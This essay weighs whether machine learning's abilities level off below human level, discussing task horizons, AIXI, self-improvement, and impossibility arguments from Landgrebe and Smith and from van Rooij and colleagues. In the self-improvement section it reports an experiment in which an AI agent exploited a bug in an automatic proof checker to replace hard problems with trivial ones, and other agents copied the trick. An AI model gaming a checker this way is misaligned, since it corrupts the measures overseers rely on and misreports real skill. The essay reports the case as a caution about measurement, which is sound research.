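*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. It also uses the formula to calculate the accuracy needed for a given horizon. If the horizon starts at one step and doubles every period, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. Each gain is smaller than the one before, so exponential growth in the horizon requires diminishing returns in accuracy.

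Whether the horizon has a ceiling depends on whether accuracy is heading for 100% or for a value just below it. If 0.1% of steps will always go wrong, accuracy stays below 99.9% and the horizon never exceeds 693 steps. The two cases are hard to tell apart on a chart of accuracy. Suppose two systems both start with a 1% error rate. One halves its error rate each year, and the other halves only the part above 0.1%. After five years their accuracies are 99.97% and 99.87%, a difference that a test with a few hundred questions could not detect, but their horizons are 2,218 and 541 steps.

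The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task and that the system never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The models received a list assigning numbers to many common words, then had to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet by the fifteenth step, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would not have happened until the sixty-ninth.

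Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier answers, later answers got worse, even from larger models. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. In another test, with all the words given at once, the researchers looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, with 0.8 in place of 0.5, those lengths correspond to accuracies of 99.99% and 99.81% per step. An 18-fold difference in task length therefore corresponds to a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point in accuracy per step.

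Self-correction lets a system complete longer tasks. If a system always makes mistakes on 0.1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.01% of steps stay wrong, and its horizon is 6,931 steps instead of 693. An error floor therefore limits the length of tasks a system can complete only if some mistakes escape every check. Sinha and colleagues left self-correction out of their accuracy measure, and they warn that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

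A capped horizon might also be no worse than a person's. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also become less reliable as tasks get longer and harder, so a machine might never count as human-level if it had to succeed half the time at every length. It proposes comparing machines' reliability with people's at each length. By that standard, a permanent cap of 693 steps would support the asymptote view only if skilled people could do better.

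### A version that needs no scale

A defender of the asymptote view can avoid these problems by stating it in terms of tasks instead of a curve. The view then claims that no machine-learning system will ever match skilled people on at least one particular cognitive task. Testing a system against this claim only requires ranking it against people on one task at a time, and relabelling the scale cannot change the result. The claim also allows machines to keep improving at the task forever, as long as their success rate stays below people's.

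The crossing claim can take the same form: one day, a single system will do every such task at least as well as skilled people. The two claims are not quite opposites, because machines might eventually master each task without any single system mastering them all. This could happen if every new model lost an old skill whenever it gained a new one, or if new human tasks appeared as quickly as machines mastered the old ones. To rule out both possibilities, we can fix a finite list of tasks and assume that later systems keep the skills of earlier ones. If machines eventually master each task on the list, the system that masters the last one can do them all. Otherwise, at least one task remains out of reach forever.

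This version of the claim does not depend on which scale is used, but it is hard to test. Each task a machine masters rules out only one candidate, and the claim stands while any candidate is left. However long we wait, we cannot prove that machines will never master a remaining task. The claim could also be true but unimportant, for example if the only task left were an obscure party game.

### Intelligence as many abilities

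Talking about tasks also helps with the objection that intelligence is not one quantity. Cappelen and colleagues took this objection from Chalmers as a possible reason to expect a technical plateau, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop it at length in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them, so for any formula that gives a system an overall score, another equally plausible formula will give it a very different score. They cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also thinks it is difficult to rank all possible systems in a simple hierarchy with humans at one level.

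They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", combining superhuman ability at some things with subhuman ability at others, and remarkable insight with errors that few people would make. People have odd gaps too. We fall for optical illusions and can't work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, but we don't conclude that we lack general intelligence.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, it is misleading to picture a machine line crossing a human line. They accept that on a single scale, a machine going from below human intelligence to above it would have to pass through human level, just as a climber has to pass the three-quarter mark on the way to a summit. But they deny that there is a well-defined summit. Suppose people score 100 at both arithmetic and vision, while a machine scores 150 at arithmetic and 50 at vision. The machine's average is 100, which is human level. If its arithmetic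 improves without limit and its vision never improves, its average will also rise without limit, but its lowest score will stay at 50.

Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number predicted most of the variation in scores on benchmarks that many models had taken, which counts somewhat against this objection. They also cite an analysis in which most of the differences between models were covered by general capability and a second dimension, a talent for coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. This second profile is common among Claude models. So one number describes today's AI models fairly well. But the data cover 179 models and no people, and a pattern among similar systems may not extend to the comparison with humans that matters here.

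The strict sense of human level avoids the problem of weights, because a system that is at least as good as people at every task is at least as good under any weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that machines will reach this level. They write that we will probably keep some advantages over machines as long as machines are built differently from us. This is close to the asymptote view in its task form, but their argument supports it only weakly. A difference in design explains why there should be gaps at any given time, but it doesn't show that any particular gap will last. Engineers can work on each gap they find or join several specialised systems together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity as things that AI handles badly, but they don't argue that machines could never master them.

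They also warn critics not to infer a general lack of intelligence from a few absurd mistakes, since a mistake reveals a gap in one ability, not a low position on some overall scale. The strict asymptote view, however, requires only one gap that never closes, not a general lack of intelligence.

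## Why might the ceiling lie above human level?

Machine learning could have a ceiling and still surpass human-level intelligence before reaching it. The best-known reason to expect this is that human-level intelligence already exists in human brains.

### The brain as an existence proof

Harris said that the brain proves matter can produce general intelligence. Chalmers turns this thought into an argument with three premises:

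1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its inner processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

He concludes that human-level AI will exist within centuries, unless disasters or other "defeaters" prevent it. He defines human level by an average person, but emulations of skilled people in every field, running together as one system, would also meet the strict standard.

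The second premise is the most doubtful in practice. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers guessed that people would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed another century for any remaining structure that matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were rough guesses.

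The first premise has critics too. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same quantum processes. This is a good answer to whether any machine could match people, but it doesn't show that machine learning could, because the programs that learning algorithms produce run on ordinary computers.

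Even if all three premises are true, an emulated brain is not a product of machine learning. It copies what a brain already knows and can do, whereas a learning algorithm has to learn these things from examples. Chalmers lists machine learning as one of several possible routes to human-level AI, along with emulation, artificial evolution and writing the program by hand. He also says that if human-level AI is possible at all, some learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it. The crossing claim depends on this step, but he offers it as his opinion, without a separate argument. Emulation also gives no reason to expect machines to surpass us by much, except in speed, because a better emulation is just a more faithful copy of a person.

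Chalmers's second argument starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight by keeping the variations that worked. He argues that people can plan, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster. This argument is closer to machine learning, because training a neural network also improves a system through a very large number of small changes, and nobody has to understand how the finished system works.

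Evolution may have produced intelligence only through extraordinary luck, which would weaken the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders how hard it is to evolve intelligence lives on a planet where it happened, so our existence is poor evidence that it is easy. Octopuses support the argument a little, since they evolved considerable intelligence separately from us. Chalmers now gives the argument only a secondary role, partly because of this problem and partly because hundreds of millions of years of evolution may involve more complexity than we can reproduce.

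The brain is itself a learner, which arguably makes the existence proof more relevant. Newborns can't speak, read or do arithmetic, yet some become mathematicians after a few decades of experience. So at least one learning system reaches human level, and with far less text than a language model needs. But a baby's brain starts with a structure that took evolution a very long time to produce. The example shows that learning can lead to human level from the right starting point, not that engineers will find one or could make up for its absence with an affordable amount of data and computing power.

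Chalmers's qualification about defeaters makes this gap easy to miss. He also counts resource limitations as possible defeaters, and notes that a shortage of resources could equally mean that we never had the capacity. If training a human-level system took more energy than humanity will ever produce, no such system would ever exist, but his conclusion could still be true because a defeater had intervened. The philosopher Jesse Prinz pointed out in a commentary on the paper that the predicted outcome is only as likely as the absence of defeaters (Prinz 2013).

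### Limits on any intelligence

Theory supplies part of what the existence proof lacks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, describe an idealised learner called AIXI. It starts with every computable hypothesis about how its surroundings work and considers simpler hypotheses more probable. It revises the probabilities as it observes more, and always takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed:

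$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the system, $\mu$ is an environment containing a task, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the system's expected reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The sum runs over all computable environments.

No computer can run AIXI, because its calculation never finishes. But Genewein and colleagues report that computable algorithms can approximate it from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. So, at least in theory, learning itself has no ceiling at a middling level of intelligence. This is the best available reply to the claim that every kind of machine learning must stop short of human-level intelligence.

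This reply is weak if the concern is practical. Brute-force versions of these algorithms need very rapidly growing computing power to make steady gains in score. A high average score also doesn't guarantee success at every task, as in the earlier example of a machine with superb arithmetic and poor vision. AIXI is optimal across all environments taken together, but a specialised system can beat it on a particular set of tasks.

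Legg and Hutter's measure also puts an upper limit on intelligence itself. Its weights add up to at most 1, and they cap the total reward in each environment at 1, so no score can exceed 1. Every real system stays below AIXI's score, however much it improves. This limit applies to all intelligence, including ours, so it can't be below human level. To support the asymptote view, a limit would have to apply to machine learning but not to people.

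Most limits from physics and logic apply to brains as well as computers. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, and mathematical questions that no program can settle. The researchers add that it is rarely possible to tell from such limits whether a particular achievement is possible. For example, no computer will ever play provably perfect chess by searching every line of play, because there are far too many, yet programs play extremely well without doing so. Some limits will matter in practice, since nobody can hurry an experiment on a living organism that is too complex to simulate, but human scientists have to wait for the same experiments.

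People have limits that computers lack. According to Genewein and colleagues, a digital system can run faster on better hardware, hold far more in working memory, make exact copies of itself and share what each copy learns. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems.

The condition about groups matters because the report is mostly about what happens after AI reaches human level. If each system is as capable as a person, a million of them working together could plausibly outdo any individual. It is less clear what a million systems could do if they all fell short in the same way. Suppose 101 copies vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each copy's chance is 40%. Copies of one model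 also tend to make the same mistakes, so even with a 60% chance each, the group may do little better than a single copy. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much near-identical language models gain from working together.

### Would a limit just below us be a coincidence?

Nothing in physics or mathematics makes human intelligence a natural stopping point. Today's AI systems already do many things as well as people, so if machine learning has a ceiling, it would be a surprising coincidence for it to fall in the narrow gap between current machine abilities and human ones.

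Chalmers gave an early form of this argument. He finds it implausible that our ability to create intelligence happens to run out exactly at human level. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest intelligence possible. The AI researcher Drew McDermott said it would be surprising if the least intelligent mind that could build a civilisation were as intelligent as the best possible mind. Chalmers replied that it would be surprising if the two were even close.

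The argument is stronger the more room there is above human level. On the earlier scale with people at 100, a machine at 90 whose ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere up to 150 had a 17% chance of stopping below human level. If the ceiling could be anywhere up to 1,000, the chance is about 1%, or about 4% if the ceiling is equally likely to fall within each doubling of the scale rather than at each point. The theoretical limits suggest that there is plenty of room, but they don't provide these numbers or show that machine learning can use all that room. The argument also gives no reason to reject a ceiling far below human level. Only progress can rule that out, so the argument would have sounded much weaker forty years ago.

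A limit near human level need not be a coincidence, because language models learn from text that people wrote and from people's judgements of their answers. Similarly, when two students make the same twelve mistakes in an exam, the explanation may be that one copied from the other. Genewein and colleagues call one version of this idea the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human concepts can recombine them but can't form new ones from raw data.

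Whether human data limits a learner in this way depends on the training method. Even if it does, Genewein and colleagues suggest that the barrier could hold an individual system at human level, whereas the asymptote view needs a ceiling below it. But skilled people form new concepts, so a system that could never do so would permanently fall short of the strict standard, however well it did everything else. The common-cause reply therefore has some force against the coincidence argument for methods that depend on human data, but none for methods that rely mainly on simulations, experiments or the system's own trial and error.

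The coincidence argument also treats ability as a single quantity, which may make a permanent shortfall look less likely than it is under the strict standard. Suppose there are 100 separate tasks, each with a 1% chance that machine learning's ceiling is below human level. If the ceilings are independent, the chance that at least one is below human level is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, even though a shortfall at any particular task would be a coincidence.

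The ceilings are probably not independent. Ho and colleagues found that one number predicts most of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, so a method that could match people on 99 of the tasks would probably do well on the hundredth too. The 37% figure is therefore too low, but nobody knows by how much. The coincidence argument is much more persuasive about most tasks than about all of them.

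### AI that improves AI

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion". Like the self-improvement argument that Cappelen and colleagues make, his assumes that machines have already reached human level, so it can't show that they will.

Chalmers notes that a system far below human level could in principle start the process, provided that it could design better systems. He separates a capacity that builds on itself, $G$, from a capacity that we care about, $H$. If $G$ is programming ability, each generation of programs might write a more capable generation. If $H$ is some kind of reasoning, it will rise with $G$ as long as the two are correlated. Chalmers needs only a loose connection between them, in which a high enough $G$ guarantees any level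 of $H$ that we name.

Suppose that programming ability, $G$, starts at 1 and doubles with each generation, and that reasoning ability is $H = 90 - 40/G$. Then $H$ goes from 50 to 70, 80 and 85, exactly like the halving machine, and never reaches 90. Reasoning ability stays below the human level of 100 forever, even though programming ability grows without limit. Chalmers's condition is stronger than it sounds, because it rules out this case by assumption. He says that how far such capacities rise together is a substantive open question.

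Chalmers also assumes that a gain in the ability to design systems leads to a proportionate gain in the systems designed, which he calls the proportionality thesis. When McDermott objected that ever-smaller gains approach a limit, Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum gain for every generation. His reply therefore depends entirely on the premise that there will always be another gain of that size. Chalmers defends the premise by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

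Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds the Turing example unconvincing. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large returns will continue. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

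Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Research productivity in chipmaking fell by a factor of eighteen from 1971 to 2014, and chipmakers kept up Moore's law by devoting vastly more people and money to it. Thorstad argues that AI systems will face the same problem when they take over the research, because the easy discoveries will already have been made.

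Like the linear gains from exponentially better hardware, these figures are evidence against an explosion but don't imply a ceiling. Suppose that each advance of a given size takes twice as much research as the one before, and that the first takes a year. Ten advances then take 1,023 years if the amount of research done per year stays constant, but ten years if it doubles every year. Steady progress therefore depends on whether research effort can keep growing fast enough.

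Genewein and colleagues think the ceiling might lie above human level. They estimate that each year hardware yields 1.5 times as much computing for the same money, investment in hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together these multiply effective computing power by about ten a year. Chipmakers took four decades to expand their research effort eighteenfold. Once AI systems can do research as well as people, running eighteen times as many of them would take a little over a year of such growth, or about two years if investment stayed flat.

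This calculation also assumes artificial researchers as capable as human ones. Genewein and colleagues make a weaker, more useful claim. They think harder research will be only a minor obstacle unless AI progress stops before the systems become useful research assistants. An assistant can save researchers time while being well below human level in general, so this claim gives some reason to expect machines to get closer to human level. But speeding up research doesn't remove a ceiling on what it can achieve.

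Bottlenecks may also limit how much the assistant can speed things up. If a tenth of the work in a research project can't go any faster, and the other nine-tenths goes $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/s}$$

This is 5.3 when $s$ is 10, 9.2 when $s$ is 100 and 9.9 when $s$ is 1,000. It approaches ten but never reaches it. Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to the parts of an algorithm, and he expects physical tasks such as mining materials, building factories and generating power to cause similar delays. A bottleneck of this kind puts an asymptote on the speed of research but not on its results, so research that is never more than ten times faster could still lead to human-level machines.

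Thorstad is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. He objects to claims that it will then go orders of magnitude further, so he isn't arguing for the asymptote view. He also says that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that aims only a little beyond present knowledge. His case is therefore weaker the closer machines already are to human level.

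His example of population growth makes a similar point. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The model was wrong about infinity, but anyone who extrapolated the rapid growth to predict a population of 8 billion was right.

There is still little direct evidence of how much AI speeds up its own development. Genewein and colleagues report that AI already helps with writing research code, designing chips and producing training data. They also report that algorithms have become steadily more efficient for a decade, mostly through many small improvements. But the number of researchers and their funding grew enormously over the same period, so we can't tell from the steady trend how much of the improvement came from AI. Genewein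 and colleagues say that there is no historical precedent for forecasting the process, and that it could accelerate sharply or fizzle out.

Progress could stall if systems improve only at what their designers can measure. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A process that selected systems by their number of accepted proofs would have rewarded this trick as if it were mathematical skill.

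Genewein and colleagues expect measurement to become hardest once machines surpass people, because there will be no human solutions to compare theirs with. Below that level, people can usually recognise good work, even if checking it is slow and expensive. Poor measurement therefore gives us more reason to expect trouble above human level than to expect a ceiling below it. The main exceptions are skills people have but can't easily judge, such as choosing a research question that will prove useful in ten years.

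## Do arguments that machine learning cannot reach human level succeed?

The reasons for expecting machine learning's limit to lie above human level are not proofs, so a sound argument that it can't reach human level would override them all. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith attempted such an argument in 2023, based on the complexity of the brain, and a group of cognitive scientists attempted another in 2024, based on how much computation learning requires. An older criticism of AI is more modest and concerns what we can infer from early success, but it is easy to mistake for a proof of impossibility.

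### The first-step fallacy

In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012) criticised people who treat every advance in AI as a step towards human intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes his definition of the fallacy as the belief that researchers "have been inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI" since their earliest work, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

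The argument has only two premises. The first is that a program can succeed at a task even if its method stops far short of human intelligence. The second is that the people who celebrate the success have no separate evidence that the method can get that far. It follows that the success alone doesn't show that machines are on a path to human intelligence.

Steady progress in machine learning doesn't prove that it will reach human-level intelligence, but it does not follow that it won't. In 1903, somebody could have correctly told the Wright brothers that a twelve-second flight didn't prove that aeroplanes would ever cross the Atlantic, yet an aeroplane crossed it nonstop sixteen years later. We do know that no monkey will climb to the moon, but we know it from the height of trees and the distance to the moon.

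Mitchell lists the same mistake first among four that she thinks lead to overconfident predictions about AI. Such predictions have failed for decades. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1980s, companies adopted expert systems, programs that followed rules from human specialists. The programs often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had relied on common sense that they never put into the rules. Dreyfus and Mitchell both think that people who expect smooth progress to human intelligence overlook the obstacle of common sense.

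Mitchell also explains why a success may be smaller than it looks. A neural network can learn a shortcut, a statistical pattern that gives the right answers on a test for the wrong reasons. Tests with names like "reading comprehension" cover only a narrow part of the skill they are named after. And tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa, so a program that has mastered Go may still be unable to do things that people do without thinking, such as walking down a crowded pavement.

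Mitchell comes closest to arguing that machine learning has a limit when she denies that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research suggesting that abstract thought depends on the body, and she thinks emotions and social life may be inseparable from intelligence. If so, a system that only takes in data might lack something that people have. But engineers could train learning systems in robot bodies, and she doesn't claim that this would fail. She also calls common sense the current frontier of AI research and recommends studying how young children acquire it, so she probably doesn't think machines could never have it.

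Defenders of the crossing claim can reply that a success is still some evidence. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a method leads to human level, and that an early success was 90% likely if it does and 60% likely if it doesn't. After seeing the success, they should raise their estimate to 60%. Ten independent successes of this kind would raise it to 98%.

In practice, machine learning's successes are rarely independent. If a lack of common sense will keep it from reaching human level, it may still succeed at ten tasks that need none, so those successes should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it will get there. A success counts for much more if critics had said in advance that the task required the missing ability.

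The accusation of fallacy is also weaker against today's language models than it was against Deep Blue, which could only play chess. One language model can translate, write essays and write programs, and Ho and colleagues found that a single number predicts most of the variation in such models' test scores. This is evidence of a continuum, at least across those tests. Nobody knows whether the continuum extends to human level at everything, but people who cite it are arguing from more than one isolated success. The monkey had also covered less than a ten-millionth of the distance to the moon, whereas a system that could already do nine-tenths of the tasks on a fixed list would have a much smaller share left to cover, even though the last tenth might require something new.

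### The brain as a complex system

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument in eight steps. The main ones are:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
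2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to build a model that predicts how a complex system will behave.
5. Therefore, nobody can engineer a machine with intelligence equal to or greater than ours.

The other steps draw consequences from this, including that there will never be a technological singularity. The conclusion has no time limit and covers every machine people might engineer, whether it learns from data or follows hand-written rules.

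In Landgrebe and Smith's technical sense, a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and averaging over time and space loses information about it. They say that even an approximate model of such a system will fail, because its results drift away from reality exponentially. For example, if an error starts at one millionth and doubles every second, it will exceed 1 after twenty seconds. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller delays this by only ten seconds.

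Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system. He objects that the claim that such systems "cannot" be modelled could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model them or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second, stronger claim, but most of their evidence supports the weaker one. For example, they often write of "existing" mathematics and "known" types of model.

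Landgrebe and Smith give the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Mathematicians know this because assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof for complex systems. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model but, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, they say that leaders in the field have ruled out the revolution that AGI would require. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. The comparison with perpetual motion also fails, because well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion machines and nobody has found a law that rules out AGI.

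The claim that engineers must emulate the brain is more important for machine learning. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its inner workings, from simulating it, which only requires producing the same results. Two programs can sort a list of names by different methods and produce the same list. Rapaport thinks AI only has to perform within the range of human intelligence, by whatever method works. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

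Landgrebe and Smith also say that inexact predictions aren't enough for a machine acting in the real world. In their view, a self-driving car needs the reliability of a mathematical proof. But human drivers don't have that reliability, and people manage in a complex world with very incomplete knowledge of it. If imperfect models made general intelligence impossible, we wouldn't have it either. Exponential drift prevents anyone from predicting exactly what a particular person will say an hour from now, but it doesn't prevent a machine from saying something sensible then, just as a weather simulation can produce realistic storms without getting the date of any real storm right.

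One of their claims about machine learning already looks wrong. They wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data a neural network would need to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. A few months after ChatGPT was released, Rapaport wrote that it arguably did respond appropriately, though he denied that it understood what it was saying.

Rapaport's reply defends machines in general better than it defends machine learning. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to somebody who says that we can only reach the moon by ladder and that no ladder is long enough, when a rocket could get there. He adds that machine learning combined with hand-written programs for common sense may also be too short a ladder, but that we may still need it to climb into the rocket. He agrees with many researchers that neural networks are unlikely to achieve AGI on their own, and says that Landgrebe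 and Smith's argument shows at most this. Somebody could accept his whole reply and still believe that machine learning cannot reach human level, although his points about emulation and perfection apply to learning systems too.

His standard is also looser than the strict one. He says that an imperfect model of the brain might get a machine within the range of human abilities, or "perhaps asymptotically close to" it. The asymptote view itself predicts that machines will get asymptotically close from below. And a machine could be within the range of human abilities and still be worse than skilled people at many tasks. The answer therefore depends on how large the remaining errors are, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument gives no way to estimate them.

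### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so they think a machine with a human-like mind is possible in principle. But they argue that learning to behave like people from examples of human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

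They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer has examples of what people do in different situations, with no errors or irrelevant details, and may use any machine-learning method, including those not yet invented. A suitable program is also guaranteed to exist.

Each example is a pair $(s, b)$, in which $s$ is a situation and $b$ is something a person did in it. The pairs come from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A situation takes up to $n$ bits to describe. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a person might display in situation $s$. Given a way of sampling from $\mathcal{D}$ and a maximum program length $K$, the engineer has to find a program no longer than $K$ for an algorithm $A$ that satisfies:

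$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The left side is the probability that $A$ does something human-like. The fraction $|B_s|/|B|$ is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, so $\epsilon(n)$ is the required improvement on chance. The engineer only has to succeed with probability at least $\delta(n)$. Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

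This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which 10 are human-like in any given situation, so a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If situations take $n = 100$ bits to describe and $\epsilon(n)$ is $1/n^2$, the program has to succeed only 1.01% of the time.

van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their Ingenia Theorem states that it is intractable. In other words, no method can solve it in an amount of time that grows only as fast as some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

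The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It involves strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is very hard. A fast method for it would lead to fast methods for a huge family of other problems that nobody has managed to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, though nobody has proved it.

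The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give them to the method as training data.
3. Test the program that it finds on new strings. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

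This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and almost always correctly. If Hirahara's problem is as hard as computer scientists believe, that is impossible, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like until somebody tests it rigorously. An article in the Dutch trade publication Computable about their work makes the stronger claim that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AGI through machine learning.

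Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, intractability would not set a strict limit on progress. Suppose, for illustration, that learning to handle situations of $n$ bits takes $2^n$ steps and that a computer performs a billion steps per second. Situations of 30 bits then take about a second, those of 60 bits take more than 36 years, and those of 100 bits take about 40 trillion years. But if computing power grew tenfold every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate effective computing power now does, the computer could handle about 3.3 more bits each year. Progress would be steady, with no upper limit for as long as the growth lasted.

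The growth could not last long enough. Situations of 1,000 bits, only a line or two of text, would require almost 300 years of growth and a 302-digit number of steps, which is more than any physical computer could perform. An intractability result of this kind would therefore set a practical limit, though it wouldn't by itself show where that limit is or that it will matter within decades.

### Guerzhoy's reply

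In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof uses $\mathcal{D}$ for two different things. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. The proof depends on this broader definition because the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance don't have to resemble anything a person would do. A method that learns human behaviour well might be useless on them, in which case the second step of the proof fails.

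If AI-by-Learning instead means learning from any such distribution, the proof may be valid, but then the theorem implies only that some patterns are too hard to learn from examples, even though a fast program could produce them. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the same proof to image recognition. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so "labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs, could replace "human behaviour" throughout. The proof would then show that training a program to classify those photographs is infeasible, but researchers trained one in 2012. It would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

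A class of problems can be intractable even though many of its members are easy. Deciding whether a logical formula made up of several conditions can be true is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but easy if every condition has only two parts. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people's sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. Learning methods can use such structure through inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images.

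Defenders of the theorem might answer that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary after all. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. Some of those computations, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography, are practically impossible to learn from their inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy responds that people can't keep such long calculations in their heads. Learning becomes much easier if the training data includes the steps they write down, and easier still if it includes a program for the calculation. A more basic reply is that people don't learn scrambling functions from examples either. They follow instructions, and a machine that follows the same instructions matches them.

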